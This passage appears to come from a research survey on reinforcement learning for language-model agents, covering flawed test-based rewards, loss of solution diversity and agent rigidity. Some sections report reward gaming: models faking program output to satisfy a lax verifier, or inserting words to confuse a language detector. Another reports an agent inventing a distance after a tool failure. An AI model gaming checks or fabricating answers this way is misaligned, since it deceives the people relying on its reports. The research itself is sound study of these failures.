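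These results show what the reward favours, but not that the trained model became rigid. As in the tool-use experiments, the scores measure skill, which a model could lose just because part of its training went to learning useless details. The scores also don't show whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches.

Researchers could use the same trained models to test for rigidity by writing new issues that ask for something different from what the project released, such as another function name or warning text. They would then count how often each model followed the issue and how often it reproduced the released version. If models trained on the original tasks reproduced the released version more often than models trained on the audited ones, the flawed rewards would be a likely cause.

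### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Loosening the tests so that they reject fewer correct patches could let more wrong ones pass, and wrong patches already pass often. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 26% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong by finding an input on which each patch broke something that had worked before. They could not determine whether another 37% were correct.

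Their extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training but made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could not show whether the model had started writing fewer wrong patches.

Liu and colleagues did find a benefit from stricter tests. They trained one model on 4,889 tasks whose tests had been too loose, and another on the same tasks with strengthened tests. The second model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the first never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. They again did only one run per set, but their experiment had far more tasks with improved tests than the other experiment, which had 143.

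The instructions for strengthening the tests ruled out checks on private helper functions, the reference fix's wording and other details of its implementation. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the program's established behaviour, so the tests could become stricter without rejecting correct solutions that differed from the reference fix.

### Random and systematic errors

Some studies of unreliable verifiers seem to suggest that flawed tests hardly matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems while deliberately corrupting the test results. In their main experiment, the verifier swapped passes and failures for a whole group of rollouts with probability $p$.

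Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, summarises Plesner and colleagues' finding as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise with little loss. In the team's expanded experiments, the average score stayed within one percentage point of error-free training at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

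The mathematics explains why such noise does so little harm. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. This happens with probability $p$, so the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 15% noise, this is $0.7A$, so the training signal is weaker on average but still points in the right direction. The verifier's noise is also random and independent each time a problem comes up in training, so misleading results tend to cancel out over many repetitions.

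*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a more general condition for random errors in a simplified model of GRPO. The direction of learning depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. If $J$ is positive, the model improves, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5, so training should still work.

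Hidden tests reject the same kinds of correct patches every time, rather than at random. For example, a test that imports `get_annotation` always rejects a patch that names the function `read_type_hint`. Suppose 70% of a model's correct patches use the first name and 30% the second. The table compares a verifier that rejects 30% of correct patches at random with one that rejects every patch that uses the second name.

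| Verifier | Correct patches rejected | Average reward with `get_annotation` | Average reward with `read_type_hint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Systematic errors | 30% | 1 | 0 |

If neither verifier accepts wrong patches, both have a $J$ of 0.7, but only the second rewards the model for using one particular name. The overall error rate therefore cannot show whether a verifier trains the model into an arbitrary habit.

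*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic verifier errors by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the true answer can always be checked. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.2% instead of 85.6%, and OLMo3-7B reached 93.0% instead of 93.5%. The harm to OLMo3-7B was greater when the verifier instead required the mark, and the model reached only 84.6%.

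In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have seen slow but successful training and missed a large change in behaviour. This is the clearest evidence here that false negatives can shape how a model responds, although answering in Chinese is not itself a failure to adapt to a new situation.

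Systematic false positives did more damage in these experiments. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", both models learned to write fake program output with made-up numbers, and their accuracy fell to 2% or less.

Persistent errors are sometimes less harmful. Chuyifei Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Python problems whose ordinary tests accepted some wrong programs, and compared it with one trained on a much larger set of tests. After 400 steps, their scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The untrained model had already produced the wrong programs, and they did not become more common during training.

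The arithmetic experiments may understate the harm that false negatives do in real coding tasks. In those experiments, a model can avoid every false negative by switching to Chinese and then improve at the arithmetic. In SWE-Gym, each flawed task has its own unstated detail, such as the text of a warning or an extra function, so no single change of style satisfies them all. This could be one reason the audited tasks produced better models and not just faster learning. With only 80 training steps, slower learning could look like a lasting loss, but it would not by itself explain why the models trained on the original tasks got worse after step 30.

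A model could still earn reward across many flawed tasks with a broader strategy, such as trying to recall the released fix or adding whatever else the hidden tests might check, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

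## Training with rewards that accept every correct solution

A model can settle on one solution even when every correct solution earns the same reward. Researchers have found this in puzzles, so path-matching rewards and hidden tests tied to one fix cannot be the only causes of narrow behaviour. Often, though, the model can still carry out solutions that it no longer chooses.

### Measuring variety among correct answers

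d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, introduced ModeBench, a set of puzzles that each have several correct solutions. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic checker.) The verifier gives every correct answer the same reward and also identifies which solution mode, or distinct correct solution, the model found. Answers that differ only in presentation count as the same solution.

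| Task | What the model has to produce | What counts as a different solution | Known solutions per problem, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for three blank points, so that no two linked points match | A different colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target from three numbers | A different calculation | 4.5 |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 |
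| Algebra | A series of operations that solves an equation for $x$ | A different series of intermediate equations | 5 |
| Pantry | Ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

Counting the distinct solutions in a batch of answers would be a poor measure of variety, because the count also rises when a model simply gets more answers right. ModeBench therefore looks only at correct answers. If $q_c$ is the share of them that use solution $c$, the diversity score is

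$$D = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

$D$ is the chance that two correct answers picked at random use different solutions. Suppose a problem has two solutions. If the model uses each half the time, $D = 1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5$. If it uses one of them 90% of the time, $D = 1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$, and if it always uses the same one, $D = 0$. The "effective" number of solutions is $1/(1-D)$, which is 2, 1.22 and 1 in these three cases.

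### Fewer solutions after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on each of the five tasks with GRPO and two related methods, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way, and afterwards it did so for as few as 22. This was not because the models were failing to learn. With Dr. GRPO, the share of correct answers rose in all 15 combinations of task and model size that the team tested.

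The most extreme case was a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on the Python task. At first, the text of its eight attempts was different each time on almost every problem. By the end, all eight attempts were identical on every problem in all five training runs.

The team also tested seven large models from 2026 without training them further. Their average diversity scores ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to 1.17 to 1.47 effective solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in 1,024 attempts at 128 of the harder problems, but 95.1% of pairs of its answers to the same problem were identical. If it had chosen evenly among the known solutions, about 19% of pairs would have matched. More attempts helped little, and with 512 per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four Python solutions on average, out of several hundred.

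These results do not show that reinforcement learning narrowed the large models, because the team had no earlier versions of those models to compare with. The prompts also asked for exactly one answer, so always giving the same correct one is not a mistake. Some of the narrowness came from the prompts. When the team removed hints about the order of operations from the algebra prompts, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more distinct solution on average. The small trained models stayed just as narrow without the hints.

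### How a neutral reward produces a favourite

A solution that the model already prefers comes up more often in training, so training reinforces it more often.

Consider again the task with two steps that work in either order. Suppose both orders earn a reward of 1, and of ten rollouts, five do A then B, three do B then A, and two fail. As before, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failure gets −2. The total advantage is therefore +2.5 for A then B, but only +1.5 for B then A.

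d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model in which each solution has a score, and a higher score makes the solution more likely. On average, an update raises the score of a correct solution $c$ by

$$\Delta z_c = k\,\pi_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the solution's current probability and $k$ is the same for every correct solution. The table applies this rule to the example, with GRPO's advantages and a step size of 1.

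| Updates | A then B | B then A | Failure | Share of correct attempts that do A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 70.3% | 27.0% | 2.8% | 72.3% |

At first, both orders become more likely and failures become less likely. From the second update, the order B then A becomes less likely, even though every attempt that uses it still earns the full reward. Its score keeps rising, but the score for A then B rises faster, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.

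The process is hard to reverse because a solution earns no reward unless it appears in a rollout. A solution with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts. At a probability of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%.

Penalizing wrong answers does not restore the lost variety of solutions either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that when training makes an error less likely, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so most of the gain goes to whichever already dominates.

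*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward. But a model that always succeeds gets the same reward whether it uses one solution or ten, and in the simplified model $k$ shrinks towards zero as failures disappear. How far the narrowing goes therefore depends on how soon the model stops failing.

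A narrow verifier would add to this process by directly penalising the solution "B then A", and it would also determine which solution the model settles on. With a neutral verifier, the model usually settles on whichever solution it preferred at the start. None of the ModeBench experiments included a narrow verifier, so they do not measure how much extra narrowing one would cause.

### Solutions that the model can finish but does not start

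A model that stops using a solution may have lost the ability to carry it out, or it may still have that ability but no longer start the solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished these possibilities using Countdown problems, for which a program can list every solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and saved copies of the model during training.

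Between training steps 50 and 275, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. On the 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps, that share also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, so losing the harder problems does not fully explain the drop.

Zhou and Li then wrote the start of a solution for the model. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, they might supply "4 ×". The trained model completed a solution with the chosen opening in 21.2% of attempts when they supplied it, compared with 1.8% when they didn't. Given 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of attempts and the step-50 model completed 47.5%. That difference could be chance because there were so few openings,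 but the later model had clearly not forgotten how to finish these solutions.

A theorem prover trained with reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026). It solved 42 of 244 problems when sampled normally and 60 when researchers gave it varied proof outlines to start from.

A general request for variety worked much less well. When Zhou and Li asked the trained model to use a different method, the share of solutions it found rose by only 1.4 percentage points. This matters for agents because when a tool fails, the agent finds out that its usual method won't work but is rarely given the first step of another one.

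Longer tasks are harder to finish as well as to start. When a trained model was given a first calculation that it no longer chose by itself, it still reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on one set of maths problems and 71.3% on another. But in Countdown tests that varied how much work remained after the opening, results became less reliable as the remaining work grew.

### Narrowing on problems the model has not solved

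A model's behaviour on a problem can change during training even while every attempt fails and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems, counted the different final answers that each gave during training, and drew the same number of answers from the untrained models for comparison. The models in training gave fewer different answers than the untrained ones on problems they had not yet solved, and eventually solved fewer of the training problems too.

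This is probably because one network handles all the problems, so a tendency to concentrate on one answer carries over from problems it has solved to those it hasn't. Each of these problems has a single correct final answer, so the model lost only variety among wrong answers. That loss still matters because a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer is less likely to find the right one. Strict verifiers on some tasks might therefore also narrow a model's behaviour on tasks with fair verifiers, although this experiment did not test that.

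Song and colleagues penalised each answer according to how many others in the same batch matched it. The number of different answers in a batch of eight rose from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems and stayed at about 2.3 on solved ones. On new problems, models trained this way did better than models trained with ordinary GRPO, particularly when they had many attempts.

### Replaying each solution found

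d'Aliberti and colleagues tried to break the feedback loop by storing one example of every correct solution that the model finds, up to 16 per problem. Throughout training, their method returns to these examples and gives each stored solution for a problem equal weight. A solution that the model found once therefore gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. The team calls the method Re:Max when it is combined with MaxRL, and Re:Dr when it is combined with Dr. GRPO.

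The table shows the effect of adding replay, averaged over the tasks. Accuracy here is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Model | Change in accuracy, Re:Dr | Change in diversity, Re:Dr | Change in accuracy, Re:Max | Change in diversity, Re:Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 points | +0.294 | +30.7 points | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 points | +0.271 | +13.3 points | +0.049 |
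| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 points | +0.134 | +15.4 points | +0.088 |

Much of the gain in accuracy from replay probably comes from its supplying a training signal even when the answers in a rollout group are all correct or all incorrect. In the small model's Python runs, only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, so ordinary training had almost no signal. Giving ordinary training 50% more rollouts did not raise its accuracy to that of training with replay.

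Training on several solutions to each problem accounted for only part of the improvement. When the team stored just the first correct solution to each problem, the small model's diversity score still rose from 0.004 to 0.218, and its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 70.7%. With full replay, diversity reached 0.372 and accuracy reached 79.6%.

Replay can preserve only solutions that the model finds and the verifier can tell apart. The size of the benefit also depends on which solutions count as different. On harder Python problems, replay added 0.43 different solutions per eight attempts, but only 0.08 when the team counted a divisor and its counterpart (such as 3 and 6 for the number 18) as the same. When the team trained a larger model on eight human-written programming contest problems, replay raised the share of correct attempts during training by just 1.4 percentage points.

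### Penalties for abandoning old solutions

Another remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, as GRPO originally did. The usual penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It comes in two directions. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the current model's, then

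$$\text{reverse} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \qquad \text{forward} = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The reverse version weights each answer by how often the current model gives it, so an answer the model has dropped hardly counts. The forward version weights each answer by how often the starting model gave it, so a dropped answer counts heavily. The table shows both penalties for a starting model that used two solutions equally often.

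| Current split between the two solutions | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The reverse penalty never exceeds 0.69 here, even if the model abandons one solution completely. The forward penalty grows without limit.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. The models were trained on a collection of problems called Bird and tested on both Bird and a second collection, Spider. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with its most likely answer and with at least one of 16 attempts.

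| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

The direction of the penalty made almost no difference on Bird, but the forward penalty did better than the reverse one on Spider and on maths tests unrelated to the training. On the maths tests, the model averaged 61.0% with the forward penalty and 48.5% with the reverse one, compared with 60.4% before training. However, solving a problem in at least one of 16 attempts is only an indirect sign of variety, because it does not measure how many different correct solutions the model used.

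Li and colleagues applied their forward penalty only to problems that the model already solved reliably, which may partly explain its success. Applying a related penalty to all the training problems raised the 16-attempt score on Bird to 76.6% but lowered the single-answer score to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary KL penalties have this drawback because they discourage confidence even in correct answers.

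This kind of penalty can also preserve only the variety that the starting model had. In the pantry task, where the untrained model already used many combinations of ingredients, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty beat replay on diversity (0.931 against 0.557) and accuracy (82.5% against 79.7%). In algebra, the strong penalty cut accuracy to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay.

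Reinforcement learning sometimes narrows a model less than this, even without a special remedy. Zhou and Li examined OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model that had supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on maths rose from 50.8% to 61.3%, while the variety of its first calculations fell by only about 10%. In a Qwen model of the same size that went straight to reinforcement learning, variety fell by 30%.

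They also varied how many solutions per problem were used in supervised fine-tuning on Countdown. Models trained on one solution per problem later found 47.1% of the possible solutions to new problems, and models trained on eight found 76.6%. This is the most direct evidence here that showing a model only one path narrows what it produces. But even the models trained on one solution found a larger share than a GRPO-trained model whose reward accepted any correct answer, which found 26.8%.

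### Whether narrow output is rigidity

A model that always gives the same correct colouring has a diversity score of zero, whether or not it could find another if that one were forbidden. A score of zero could therefore reflect either a harmless preference or rigidity. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its subtitle, between the "collapse" of a model's default output and the loss of "steerability" through the prompt.

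The closest test comes from d'Aliberti and colleagues, who removed one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, from each problem. Each removal ruled out at least one known solution and left at least one other. They then checked whether any of four correct answers the model had already given was still valid. In a separate test, they let the model try up to eight more times if none of its first eight answers remained valid. The table shows how many percentage points better Re:Dr did than ordinary Dr. GRPO.

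| Task | At least one of four correct answers still valid | Valid answer found within eight more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | +19.7 | +68.4 |
| Countdown | +9.6 | +8.1 |
| Python | +7.7 | +63.7 |
| Algebra | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Pantry | +9.8 | +20.7 |

Variety is therefore useful when circumstances change, much as it was for the simulated robots that had learned several ways to move. But the first test does not measure adaptation, since the model gave its answers before the change. The second comes closer to measuring it, but it used models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and those trained with replay were also more accurate in general. A model could pass either test without taking the change into account, just because its answers vary.

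A more direct test would state the restriction in the prompt. Researchers could find the colouring each model gives most often, forbid it, and compare the model's success rate with its rate on new problems of similar difficulty. A rigid model would keep giving the forbidden colouring or do much worse than on the new problems. None of these studies reports such a test.

There is some reason to expect large models to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly coloured 128 different graphs, each with its own links and fixed colours, so it was not repeating one memorised colouring. Forbidding a colour at one point adds a similar constraint. An agent whose usual tool fails halfway through a task has a harder problem, because it may have to work out for itself what has changed and which other routes remain.

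## Trained agents in changed and unfamiliar environments

Researchers can test an agent for rigidity by training it in a world with fixed rules and then changing a rule. Lv and colleagues did this with two agents, one trained on example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning agent coped well with most of the changes, but it lost more than half its accuracy when the order of the steps was reversed. Other researchers have moved trained agents to entirely different environments and found mostly modest gains, with one large loss.

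### A small world whose rules change

The world is a database of places in Beijing with made-up names and phone numbers. Twelve tools look up details such as a place's district or ticket price. Three of them form a one-way circle: the first takes a name and returns coordinates, the second takes coordinates and returns a phone number, and the third takes a phone number and returns a name. An agent that has a phone number and wants the coordinates must find the name first. Answering a question takes between one and six tool calls.

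Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 6,050 questions, one with SFT and the other with GRPO. The GRPO reward depended 80% on the right answer and 20% on the format. Any route to the answer earned the same reward from the verifier, but the environment's tools rarely allowed more than one sensible order of steps.

Lv and colleagues tested both agents and the untrained model on 880 questions about new places. The table shows the percentage each answered correctly at the end of training. For changes to one tool at a time, it gives the average over the altered tools.

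| Change after training | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Irrelevant chat surrounds the request | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Random codes replace tool names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A familiar tool gets a different job | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| The price tools use different discounts | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| A tool returns an error, but another would work | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
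| A tool returns nothing, but another would work | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| An error message names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| An error message gives a corrected setting | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| One new tool does the work of two | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| The lookups work in the reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| The same structure appears in a medical setting | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

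A fault in one tool affects only the questions that need that tool, so several of these averages understate how badly the agents did on those questions.

The SFT agent relied heavily on what it remembered about each tool. In one test, the team kept the name of the adult-price tool but rewrote its description to forbid its old use, and added a new tool for adult prices. The SFT agent still made 23.4% of its calls to the old tool, compared with 4.8% for the reinforcement-trained agent and 1.6% for the untrained model. In another test, the team changed the discounted price to 0.1 times the original price. The SFT agent stated the new figure correctly, then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 was 94 instead of 188. Dividing by the old child discount of 0.2 gives 94.

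Reinforcement learning did not produce the better agent in every test. When the team surrounded a request with several sentences of pleasantries, the reinforcement-trained agent's accuracy fell 30 points, while the SFT agent's fell 7. The reinforcement-trained agent's accuracy can evidently fall sharply for reasons unrelated to following a fixed sequence of steps.

The team also replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The main patterns were the same, so they do not depend on the artificial tool outputs.

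### How the agents did on the four signs

The four signs of rigidity are failing to take a shortcut, to reorder steps, to switch after a failure, and to stop when a task is impossible. The reinforcement-trained agent avoided two of these failures reasonably well.

The reinforcement-trained agent did use the new shortcut tools, though not often. Each tool accounted for 4% to 15% of its calls, compared with about 1% for the SFT agent. But the untrained model used two of the three shortcuts more than the reinforcement-trained agent did, one of them for 28% of its calls. Training therefore seems to have reduced the use of some shortcuts, and SFT reduced it much more. The shortcuts also saved few calls. With the most popular one, the reinforcement-trained agent made 0.19 fewer calls per question. It used that shortcut about 0.36 times per question, so the saving would have been nearly twice as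 large if each use had replaced two calls with one.

Reversing the lookups caused much more trouble. In training, for instance, the agent had to turn a name into coordinates before it could find the phone number. After the change, it could look up the phone number directly by name, and the documentation said so. The next table shows accuracy on the ordinary and reversed questions during training.

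| Agent | Training steps | Ordinary order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 29.3 | 20.2 |
| SFT | 200 | 65.6 | 16.9 |
| SFT | 400 | 80.8 | 13.4 |
| SFT | 600 | 81.6 | 15.1 |
| SFT | 800 | 82.3 | 39.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 | 54.0 | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 | 73.6 | 41.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 160 | 81.8 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 280 | 91.4 | 43.6 |

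Lv and colleagues mostly report the gap between the ordinary and reversed scores, which widens as reinforcement learning goes on. Both scores rise, but the ordinary score rises more. The finished agent answered more than twice as many reversed questions as the untrained model, though almost all of that gain came in the first 80 steps. The rest of training added 18 points in the ordinary world and only 2 in the reversed one.

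Learning the usual order made the SFT agent worse than the untrained model on the reversed questions for most of its training. Between steps 600 and 800, its score on those questions jumped from 15.1% to 39.7%, while its score on ordinary questions rose by less than a point. Lv and colleagues do not explain the jump. It is an example of underspecification and could be partly chance.

Lv and colleagues write that both agents frequently assumed the old order still held. That would be rigidity and not just confusion, but they don't report how often it happened. The reinforcement-trained agent made 1.81 calls per reversed question instead of its usual 2.68, but this drop is not clear evidence of rigidity because some questions need fewer calls after the reversal.

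The agents' response to failures depended on how helpful the error message was. On Lv and colleagues' adaptation score, 1 means the agent switched immediately.

| What the failed tool returned | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error with no suggestion | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| An error that named a replacement | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

The reinforcement-trained agent almost always switched when the message named a replacement tool. Its training had included only basic error codes, so it had not simply learned a routine for such messages. When the message didn't suggest a tool, the agent switched less readily than the untrained model. Its score on this test peaked at 0.49 after 80 steps and then declined, even as it became more accurate on ordinary questions. Naming the replacement tool gives an agent the first step of another route, and being given a first step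 also helped Zhou and Li's models on number puzzles.

The SFT agent often carried on as if the failed call had worked. It made about 2.9 calls per question, the same as usual, so its low score does not mean that it kept retrying. The adaptation score is a poor measure of whether the final answer is right. When the distance tool required a new setting, the reinforcement-trained agent adopted it on the first try every time, yet its overall accuracy was only 68.5%.

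Neither trained agent reliably stopped when a task was impossible. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the untrained model refused to answer in 12.2% of cases and the SFT agent in 0.2%. The reinforcement-trained agent usually noticed the failure but often answered anyway. In one case, it noted that the distance tool was unavailable, decided to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and answered 10,000. In another, it correctly replied that it could not calculate the distance.

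When a question lacked a necessary fact, the SFT agent made up an answer. One question was "What is the adname for?", where "adname" is the database's word for a district. The SFT agent replied "adname" without calling a tool. The reinforcement-trained agent searched for a place called "?", found nothing and answered "Unknown".

Lv and colleagues attribute the forced answers to a reward that gives no credit for refusing. This is plausible, since every training question had an answer. They tried adding failures to the SFT agent's examples as a remedy, but they did not train a second agent by reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing, or compare a reward for one path with a reward for any path. Their experiment shows that an agent can struggle with a new order of steps even when its reward depends only on the answer and the format. A path-matching reward might have made the problem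 worse, but these results cannot show by how much.

### Moving agents to other environments

In Lv and colleagues' tests, most of the environment stayed the same. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, made a larger change by training an agent in one of five environments and testing it in the other four. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks described in text, and in BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid world.

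The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO training in each environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
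| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score in 15 of the 20 pairings in which agents trained in one environment and were tested in another. But the average gain in an unfamiliar environment was only 3.4 points, compared with 41.5 in the training environment. The agents did far better on new tasks in a familiar environment. After training only on the easier WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

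The best result in an unfamiliar environment came from training on SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score across all tasks from 28.6 to 47.1. The agent probably improved because it had learned to search for the key details of a request. In one example, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into WebShop's search box and got irrelevant products, while the trained agent searched for those details and found the right item.

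Training on BabyAI instead lowered the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and then failed to choose valid actions without it. If so, the agent had learned a habit that training never discouraged, like the Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle. But Xi and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining the agent without the list.

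Their own results also complicate the explanation. When a 3-billion-parameter version of the model trained in BabyAI with the same list, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model's loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because training in BabyAI harmed it in other runs too. For example, it scored 38.3 on WebShop after training in TextCraft alone, but 23.0 after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI. The harm therefore seems to depend on both the environment and the model.

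One example looks more like rigidity. An agent trained in ALFWorld had to answer a question in SearchQA, and its first search failed. It kept running nearly identical searches, got the same results each time and never recovered. The agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but made its searches more specific and found the answer. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent there gets little practice in learning from feedback. The example cannot show whether ALFWorld training caused the repetition or just failed to remove it.

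Training in several environments, one after another or all together, gave good results in all of them. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft kept nearly all its WebShop skill, scoring 86.3 instead of 86.5. This result is useful to developers, but it tests memory more than adaptation, because the agent had already practised in both environments.

### Larger models and better transfer

Two projects with larger models report bigger gains outside the training tasks. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, to do customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. The environment, Corecraft, has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and stock levels. It includes some problems found in real companies, such as incomplete records and searches that cut off results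 without warning.

Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and a language model checked the agent's final response against it. The reward was the share of requirements that the response met, so it did not depend directly on the agent's sequence of calls. The agent trained once on each of 1,000 tasks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
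| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most informative about unfamiliar situations, because the benchmark's tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It also averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

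In Corecraft itself, the model followed a more regular procedure after training. Given a list of computer parts, it would check that they were compatible, identify the problem, recommend a replacement and work out the new price. An agent can evidently learn a procedure and still improve elsewhere, at least when there is a good reason for the procedure.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built Corecraft, and they credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism for the transfer. They leave to future work the comparisons needed to test this, such as training on a version with synthetic tasks or simpler requirements. They also argue that gains were broadest on Toolathlon tasks structured like Corecraft's, but they break down scores by category only for the trained model.

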